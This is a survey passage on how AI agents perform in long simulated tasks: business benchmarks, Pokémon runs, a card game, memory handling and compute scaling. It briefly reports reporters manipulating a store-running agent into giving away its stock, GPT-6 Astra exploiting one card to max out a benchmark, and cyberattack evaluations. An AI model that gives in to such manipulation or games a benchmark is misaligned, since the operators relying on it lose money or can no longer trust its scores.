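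*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, mostly by writing programs that use the company's databases. It can't see how satisfied customers are, so it must infer this from cancellations and a social media feed. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

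| Test | Starting money | Best agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average of 3 runs) | 7 of 12 models ended below $200,000 on average |
| MerchantBench | RMB 3,000, including a deposit | RMB 59,460 (Qwen3.7-Max, average of 3 runs) | RMB 217,610, average of three people |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of 3 runs) | $15.8 million, a simple program without a language model |

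MerchantBench is the only one of the three with human results. Its best agent earned 27.3% as much as the people did, although none of these people had run an online shop before. They made less profit per order than the agent, about RMB 23 compared with 29, but handled 9,442 orders, nearly five times as many. They also moved into more expensive products as their cash grew and were better at changing what they sold with the seasons.

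The CEO-Bench figure overstates how well the agents usually do because it comes from each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million, but its other two went bankrupt around day 190. Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more money than they started with. Chen and colleagues put the upper limit at roughly $2.2 billion, which they call a loose estimate. They added up the most that every group of customers could pay and subtracted costs.

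Simple programs did surprisingly well in two of these tests. No agent beat the CEO-Bench program, which fixes its prices, advertises to a few groups of customers and adjusts server capacity to recent use. In MerchantBench, a program that checks the shop daily and fills empty slots from a market report earned RMB 24,480, which is more than six of the 16 combinations of model and harness did. The CEO-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair, since Chen and colleagues searched through many settings to find the program's best strategy, whereas each agent had to learn about the market during its only attempt. But both programs also have an advantage that AutoAscend had in NetHack: they apply the same rules throughout.

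The harness also affected results. In MerchantBench, a harness with planning, memory and code tools raised final assets by an average of 53% over a minimal one. In CEO-Bench, agents did worse with two commercial coding harnesses than with the researchers' own simple one. They took far fewer turns per simulated day with the commercial harnesses, possibly because those harnesses' instructions were written for software engineering.

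### Inaction, late feedback and false beliefs

A recurring failure in these simulations is that agents gradually stop working. MerchantBench gives the agent two opportunities to act each day. With the minimal harness, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of them early in the year but only 23% by the end. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities. In the first Vending-Bench, o3-mini spent long periods just skipping to the next day. The $2 fee doesn't seem to have caused this passivity, since GPT-4o mini did not sell more when Backlund and Petersson removed it.

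An agent can stay active all year and still earn far less than people do. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the minimal harness, worked steadily through the MerchantBench year and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for the people, but it earned less than a fifth as much as they did.

Agents also failed to learn from results that arrived late. In YC-Bench, half of the models accepted contracts from the trap clients more often than random choice would have. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never recorded a list of clients to avoid, although a single command would show its successes and failures with each client. The three best models kept such lists and accepted trap contracts about a quarter as often as the next best model. In MerchantBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept selling products unchanged after customers had demanded refunds for them.

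Stronger agents may be better at anticipating delayed effects. Chen and colleagues asked agents every week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt. Good forecasts may have helped them make better decisions, but a company heading for bankruptcy may also be harder to forecast.

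The third common failure is that an agent saves a false belief and keeps acting on it. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. But each product in the simulation has its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recorded day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots. It discovered the mistake when day 286 arrived. Opus had no such clear sign that its theory was wrong, since it could easily blame falling sales on something else.

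Even a correct belief doesn't help if the agent fails to act on it. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to work on one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution, much like the one Paglieri and colleagues found in NetHack. However, the YC-Bench instructions told agents to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following those instead of its own rule. In a clearer case, Grok 4.20 noted that its money would run out within a month, then accepted a contract from a client whose work it had never completed successfully.

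### Compounding profit and limited demand

The rules of a simulated economy strongly affect how much a better decision is worth. Suppose two agents start with $500 and reinvest everything they earn. One makes 5% a week and the other makes 6%, perhaps because it bargains slightly better. After 52 weeks, the first has $6,321 and the second has $10,348, or 64% more. After two years, the second would have 2.7 times as much.

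Suppose the same two agents each run a single machine whose customers can provide at most $100 of profit a week. The first agent reaches that limit in week 30 and the second in week 22. After that, extra money can't raise either agent's weekly profit. They finish the year with $4,358 and $4,800, so the gap shrinks from 64% to 10%.

| | 5% a week | 6% a week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited demand | $6,321 | $10,348 | 64% |
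| At most $100 of profit a week | $4,358 | $4,800 | 10% |

Most of these simulations combine the two effects. YC-Bench relies heavily on compounding. Completing a client's contracts builds trust, and at full trust each new contract takes half as much work. The best agents concentrated on one or two clients early and pulled ahead within about 60 days. Each completed contract also raises the salaries of everyone who worked on it by about 1%. Someone who has worked on 100 contracts earns at least twice their original salary, so an agent that takes mostly low-paying contracts can go bankrupt even if it completes them all.

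In MerchantBench, a shortage of cash limits growth at first, because the shop has to pay suppliers before customers pay it. An early profit therefore lets the agent accept more orders. Later the limit of 50 products becomes more important, and the agent can grow only by choosing better ones.

Vending-Bench 2 has a tighter limit, since the agent has one machine and a fixed stream of customers. Once the machine is always full, the main ways to earn more are to choose and price products better and to buy them more cheaply. Cheaper purchases increase the profit on each sale but don't bring in more customers. This may be one reason the leading balances have risen along a fairly straight line.

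Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete at one location. GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell from $14,428 when it operated alone to $10,530 against two rivals, and Grok 4.7's fell from $10,537 to $7,930. The agents had to share customers, and competition probably pushed prices down too.

Balances can therefore rise steeply with a small improvement in decisions and barely rise with a large one. In the example with unlimited demand, weekly growth rates would show more clearly how much better the second agent was. With limited demand, the time each agent took to reach the limit would be more informative than its final balance.

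### Real shops

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, which gives a rough check on the simulations. By August 2025, it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge, while people did the physical work. Anthropic, which hosted one of these shops, describes it as a way to see how the simulated results carry over to the physical world.

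Real customers were much harder to deal with than simulated ones. Futurism reports that an agent with $1,000 in a newspaper office bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and drove the business into financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula and can't talk an agent into a bad deal. Futurism contrasts the episode with Claude Opus 4.6's success in Vending-Bench 2, but Opus 4.6 came out after the newspaper's experiment, so its success could be due to a better model, an easier environment or both.

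Results from larger shops are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) favourably describes the first two weeks of an agent-run café in Stockholm, though many early customers may have come out of curiosity. In September, Slashdot summarised a reporter's visit to Andon Labs' agent-run shop in San Francisco, which had no customers at the time and was losing money quickly.

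In December 2026, Andon Labs published a more systematic test, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments, but the rules banned unsolicited sales messages.

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Together, they made 12 sales and lost about $2,700.

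| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but it still lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked higher. Few new businesses make a profit within 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence about what these agents could earn in a year. They do point to a task that Vending-Bench leaves out. These businesses had to find their own customers, whereas a simulated vending machine has customers walking past from the first day.

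## Memory and learning during a run

An agent that runs a simulated shop for a year produces far more text than fits in its model's context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. The model is also no longer being trained, so anything the agent learns during the run can affect its later decisions only as text, either in the context window or in files that the harness keeps.

### How an agent can lose a fact

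When an agent's history grows too long, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. Many harnesses also let the agent write notes. *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes both methods in a livestream of Anthropic's Claude playing a Pokémon role-playing game. Once the conversation passes a set number of turns, Claude writes a summary of its recent progress. It also keeps notes in a separate knowledge base.

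The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes 2,000 turns of Claude Fable 5 playing Pokémon FireRed with a much simpler harness. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. Every 20 turns, it wrote a summary, and the harness deleted the earlier messages and images. The notes stayed until the model overwrote them.

Early in the game, the agent walked into a ledge, failed to climb it and found a gap further along. It wrote in its notes that a player can only cross ledges downwards. The screenshots that showed this soon disappeared, but the note remained through dozens of summaries, and the agent never tried to climb a ledge again.

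If the agent had kept this fact only in its summaries, the fact would have had to survive about 100 rewrites, because each new summary replaces the last one. With a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have had a 37% chance of lasting to the end of the run. Notes aren't rewritten with each summary, but every edit to them in this harness replaces the whole text, so the model can still drop a line by accident.

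Some useful facts never get into an agent's notes. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini run in which one puzzle took days because the agent had skipped a conversation containing the missing hint. An agent can also delete a useful note. A viewer commenting on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a floor switch looked like, used the note in later puzzles, then deleted it while tidying its memory.

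A false note can harm an agent's performance more than a missing one. In an early run of the blogger's harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on it for more than 1,800 turns, although the screen showed otherwise. The blogger then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses.

Agents may also never read the notes they save. Karten, Zhang and colleagues showed their agents the titles of all stored notes at every step, but the agents never opened most of the notes. Agents that started with a full set of notes from an earlier run consulted them more often than agents that had to write their own.

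Another option is to keep the original record and let the agent search it, as Fox and colleagues did in NetHack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar experimental feature in the company's coding agent, which can find requirements and test results in earlier messages even if it never noted them.

Keeping the entire history in context does not solve the problem either, at least for 2025 models. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) tested agents on 25 classic text adventures, letting each agent play for up to 500 steps without shortening the history. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, models often believed they had picked up items that they had not, and they repeated old actions instead of making new plans. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, though they only had to reverse directions that were still in their context.

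### Claude, Gemini and GPT models play Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games, the player must beat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, then cross a cave called Victory Road to reach a final series of battles. Losing a battle loses the player time but does not end the game, so a persistent agent can recover from almost any setback. The table combines figures from *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* and *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* with the later account of Claude's win.

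| Model and game | Main help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red (2025) | Location, walkable tiles, pathfinder, notes | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue (May 2025) | Positions of objects, map markers, pathfinding assistant, notes | Finished in 106,505 steps and 813 hours |
| GPT-5, Red (August 2025) | Location, tile colours, a map the agent builds itself, notes | Finished in 6,470 steps |
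| GPT-5.1, Crystal (2025) | A "fairly minimal" harness | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red (2025–26) | Much as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Eight badges, but stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red (May 2026) | Also a zoom tool, stored screenshots and longer button sequences | Finished |

GPT-5 took a sixteenth as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference is weak evidence of which model plays better. A step can be one button press in one harness and a whole route in another, and Karten, Grigsby and colleagues found no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. People also watched the Gemini runs and repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and tools.

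Hours are also hard to compare, because these harnesses paused the game while the model generated its response. In a contest where the game kept running, the agent with the fewest actions, 649, came fifth, finishing in just over two hours. The winner took 1,608 actions but finished in 40 minutes. It used small neural networks that acted much faster than a language model.

The agents lost most of their time in loops. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling a gym looking for a way in, although the tree it had to cut down was on the screen. It left, returned more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost immediately. It then spent over 50,000 steps searching an office building for a key card that was lying on the floor, because it had decided that items on the floor were worthless.

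In another case, a Gemini agent spent 1,003 turns trying to fly to a power plant, which the game does not allow. The agent had written a tool to find the power plant in a menu, but it called the tool in the wrong format 842 times, so it never ran. The agent had also saved an instruction to trust the tool's output. It gave up only after scrolling through every destination and returning to the first.

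Newer Claude models got through the early obstacles much faster. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5. Both then got stuck on the same boulder puzzles, partly because they did not recognise the floor switches, so a score based on how far they got would have shown almost no difference between them. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game.

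*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes Opus 4.7 as smarter than its predecessors, but not by a large margin. New harness features may have helped it beat the game. Luck may have helped too, because early in the run the agent threw away an item for escaping caves that earlier models had used in ways that undid their progress.

Note-taking also improved. The FireRed blogger cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files organised into folders, including a file of lessons from its failures.

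In 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids, but it published no step count. In a blogger's replication, Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65. The model was told not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it wrote about an errand to collect a parcel 141 turns before the game mentioned the errand. Much of what looks like learning in these runs may therefore come from walkthroughs in the training data.

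### Ten attempts at an obscure card game

Epoch AI tests agents on Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness exploration card game that models are unlikely to have memorised. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the agent has the rulebook and a folder for notes, and plays one part of the game ten times, with up to 21 objectives to complete each time. Only the better of its last two attempts counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment. An experienced person takes two to four hours per attempt.

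At first, models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 attempts, far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. They outscored older models only because they started higher.

The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck of 24 cards before each attempt, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.1.

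Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. The agents also played individual turns badly. An in-game day ends when the player's deck runs out, and careless play uses up cards faster, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 played about 8 rounds per day, compared with 15 for an expert.

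Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing runs of ten attempts with separate runs of two. In July, results with ten attempts were roughly equal to or worse than results with two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Tests with 18 attempts, which ended in September, found little benefit beyond the first ten.

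Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it, but the best human player had also exploited it. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure broad improvement at the game rather than the discovery of one trick.

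A larger context limit helped only one of the five models that Epoch AI compared. The lower limit triggered a summary at 250,000 tokens, and the higher one at about 90% of the model's maximum, usually 880,000 to 950,000.

| Model | Effect of the higher limit (percentage points) | In objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +11.9 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
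| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.3 | −2.8 |

The smaller differences could be noise. The result for GPT-5.5 suggests that a summary can be more useful to a model than the full record, which fits the text adventures, where long histories caused confusion. Fable 5 seems to make better use of a long history, and in later tests, again only Fable models benefited from the higher limit.

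Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, argued that the test's design limited the agents' performance. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing. The flat scores in July therefore show how little the agents learned with a simple harness, and the same models might have learned more with a better one.

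### Better models, better harnesses and practice

A few Pokémon experiments changed the model and kept the harness fixed. Karten, Zhang and colleagues report that in Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones to Gemini 2.5 Pro in about half as many turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. The gap was much wider at a lighthouse where the player has to fall through a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro first avoided the pits as dangerous, then tried one after running out of safer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the next badge.

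*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares models from different companies on Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge after 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474, and Grok 4.6 after 477,140, about three times as long as Claude Opus 5. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues also varied the harness while keeping the model fixed. Their minimal harness gave the model the screen, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. The self-improving version started the same way, but the model regularly reviewed its recent play and rewrote its own instructions, notes and tools. The table shows how much of the first part of Pokémon Emerald each model completed in 24-hour runs.

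| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with notes and tools from an earlier run |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at a similar or higher cost |

The strongest model already completed almost everything without the better harness, so the harness mainly cut costs. The weakest model did worse with it, probably because maintaining notes and tools is difficult. The value of a harness therefore depends on the model, and no single figure can describe how much of an agent's performance comes from each.

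In other tests, the harness made a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that measures whether an agent succeeds and how few actions it needs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and nearly perfectly with a custom one. The software company Beam AI says the custom harness preserved the model's reasoning between turns and summarised long histories, so much of the gain may have come from memory.

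An agent can improve during a run even when the model and basic harness are fixed. In the Pokémon experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to find routes and repaired them when they failed. At first, the routes from its best programs were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. Karten, Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether such tools helped in a new game of Pokémon Red. In their main results, they report faster progress at every milestone, but in an appendix they describe agents that abandoned the helpers they had inherited and fell behind even the minimal harness.

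Better models also seem to learn faster during a run. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tested successive generations of models on long tasks and found that learning speed doubled roughly every three months. In Earthborne Rangers, the gains from practice grew from about zero in July to between 2 and 5 objectives in October, although Epoch AI also changed the agents' instructions during that time.

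## What more computation per attempt buys

An agent that practises during a run improves by using more tokens. A company can use more computation on a task in several other ways without changing the model. The model can reason for longer before each action. The harness can allow more steps, which gives the agent time to test its work and fix mistakes. The harness can also run the same task several times and keep the best result, or divide the task between several agents.

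Longer reasoning before a single answer seems to stop helping fairly early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks at that amount. The agents in their study still gained from more steps and more chances to submit an answer.

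Dividing a task between agents mainly saves time, since ten agents working for an hour use about as much computation as one agent working for ten hours. If a quarter of the work has to happen in a fixed order, ten agents finish about three times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than four times as fast. Long-horizon tasks tend to have a lot of work that has to happen in a fixed order.

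### Repeated attempts and shared failures

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance and thirty give 96%.

A correct result among thirty is useful only if a person or a test can identify it. Choosing one at random would succeed 10% of the time, the same as a single attempt. A set of software tests can often pick out the correct result with little computation, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones, and the harness delivers the first result that passes. The agent delivers a correct result 55% of the time with up to ten attempts and 68% with up to thirty. More attempts can't raise this above 69%, because nearly a third of the results that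 pass are wrong.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), quoted in METR's July 2026 note on measures of ability, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. On problems without an automatic check, however, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

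The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, but an average success rate of 10% could mean that an agent succeeds half the time on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. It would then solve about 20% of the tasks whether it had ten attempts or thirty. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on tasks near its time horizon, a third of which it always failed. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, repeated attempts could raise its overall success from 50% to at most 67%, whereas the formula would predict 99.9% after ten attempts.

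McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten as a success if any of them was correct, which assumes a perfect way to pick out a correct attempt. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, success rose only from 66% with one long attempt to 72% with ten short ones. Ten independent attempts would reach 72% even if each succeeded just 12% of the time. The agents' short attempts almost certainly succeeded much more often than that, so they must have failed on many of the same tasks each time.

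The ten short attempts helped far more on questions the models answered without tools. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), the gain was about three percentage points, and the short attempts overtook the long one only when the total budget was close to the maximum. An attempt that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair contributes nothing.

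Newer models gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though these results cover only 12 problems. This could be because newer models are better at noticing a failed approach and changing course within a run.

### Score against tokens

Researchers usually plot score against the logarithm of spending, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same distance on the graph. On many tests the result is close to a straight line. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce such a line by themselves. Suppose a test has four equal groups of tasks, which an agent solves on average once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts respectively. Ten attempts per task would solve 19% of all the tasks, a hundred would solve 43%, a thousand 68% and ten thousand 91%. Each tenfold increase adds roughly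 25 points until few unsolved tasks remain. If the test also contained tasks the agent could never solve, the line would flatten below 100%.

McFadyen and colleagues measured these curves for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets well above usual on most tests. The budgets grew by very different amounts, so the table converts the average gains into points per tenfold increase in tokens to compare them more fairly.

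| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Earlier for the two oldest models; most newer ones still rising at 10 million |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | Not by 10 million for any model |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Before 5 million for most models |
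| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | By 30 million for some models |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | Within 16,000 for every model |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is small, but the budget grew by only about a third. All these averages are uncertain, and the FrontierMath average has a margin of error of 11 points. McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, over its last doubling of tokens, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a curve that counts as still rising may be rising slowly.

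The agents could submit many answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. Most scores were lower when only the first or last answer counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it did not. Some of the 25 points may have come from guessing, since a short answer is easy to change and resubmit.

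The longest tasks in these studies come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether agents can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Across seven models, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of tokens and did not flatten. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on the corporate network with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still improving at the limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest) at a high one.

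The corporate attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours, and in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the score by about the same number of points, and around 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI describes the tokens needed as roughly proportional to the time a person needs, but its round figures rise more steeply than that: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

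Returns look better when performance is measured by task length. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon grew sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, or about 1.6 times with each doubling. This is a power law, with no sign of the shrinking gains that a logarithmic curve implies, although both describe the same kind of success data.

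The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months at the low budget would become about three months at the high one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while their savings in tokens were less regular.

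### Agents and people at larger budgets

RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, compared agents with human experts given the same amount of time. The agents led at two hours, but the experts gained more from longer budgets and overtook them. In a second July note, METR (2026) still thinks agents generally do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

Ord pointed out the same contrast in METR's cost chart for GPT-5. A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so the human line keeps climbing, while each agent's line eventually goes flat. Cunningham (2026) makes the related observation in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either can do a task for less than a person would cost or can't do it at all.

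AISI's rising curves are consistent with this. Suppose tokens cost an average of $2 per million. An attempt with 50 million tokens would cost $100, the same as 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. Fourteen hours of that engineer's time would cost $2,100. An agent's curve could therefore rise up to 50 million tokens and still flatten long before the agent cost as much as a person.

METR compared the progress that AI agents and humans make for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that making training 1% faster costs very roughly $2,500 in human work. It then started six agents from a record set in March 2026 and looked for the budget at which each agent's improvement equalled what the same money would buy in human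 work. This budget ranged from $0 to about $3,000, and the speed-up at $3,000 was little more than 1%.

Running an agent twice does not double the gain, even if the agent does more with $1,000 than a person does. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only some kinds of improvement, so a second run searches for the same kinds after the first has used up the easy ones. People can find other kinds, so their returns fall more slowly.

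Training times vary slightly from run to run, so choosing the best of many results can also make useless changes look like progress. If an agent tries 100 such changes and each measurement is off by about 1%, the best of them will typically look 2.5% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it timed their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did make real improvements, and METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of them.

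METR's harness was probably inefficient. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was computing time for experiments rather than the agent's tokens. Expensive experiments may also be related to the lower success rates that Kinniment and colleagues found on costlier tasks. But METR judged that cheaper experiments would not change the crossing points dramatically, because the agents' curves had become so flat.

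### Paying a multiple for each gain

When a score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, each further gain of the same size costs a fixed multiple of the previous one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks at $1 per task, each tenfold increase in spending adds 15 percentage points, and each success is worth $5,000. Each 15-point gain is then worth $750 per task. The last column shows what each gain would cost if the price of reaching any given success rate fell 13-fold in a year.

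| Spending per task now | Success rate | Cost of the last 15 points now | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | $9 | $0.69 |
| $100 | 50% | $90 | $7 |
| $1,000 | 65% | $900 | $69 |
| $10,000 | 80% | $9,000 | $692 |

At today's prices, raising the success rate from 50% to 65% costs more than it is worth, but a year later the step to 80% is worth paying for. The company would then spend about $770 per task instead of $100, even though every level of success had become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper while the best available performance requires more and more spending.

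The 13-fold fall comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study of the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The cost of a frontier agent might therefore fall faster than the rate used in the table, at least at first.

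However, the five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Nobody has shown that the cost of a long task with loose goals falls as quickly. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of checking work that only a person can judge. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in ten at $5 per attempt, and a reviewer paid $150 an hour needs half an hour to check each attempt, one success costs an average of $50 for the agent and $750 for the reviewer. A 13-fold fall in the agent's cost would reduce the total by 6%, from $800 to $754. If a computer could check the work at negligible cost, the same fall would reduce the cost of a success from $50 to less than $4.

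## Telling a ceiling in the environment from a limit of the agent

An agent's score can stop rising even while its model improves or its budget grows. Some causes are in the environment and would stop any agent, while others are in the agent, which includes its harness, and a better agent would not have them.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | The scoring gives no credit for a better result | Completing all 21 objectives in Earthborne Rangers |
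| Irreducible luck | Events that nobody could foresee decide some results | A football match between equal teams |
| Limited resources or demand | The environment runs out of something that further gains require | A vending machine with a fixed stream of customers |
| Shortfall in the model | A better model would do better under the same conditions | Claude Opus 4.6 failing to recognise floor switches in Pokémon |
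| Restrictive harness | The harness lacks tools, memory or time that the model could use | GPT-6 Astra playing NetHack with no tools and only 16 past observations |
| Faulty tasks or grading | Some tasks are impossible, or the grader rejects correct work | A test with 2% broken tasks, on which a perfect agent scores 98% |

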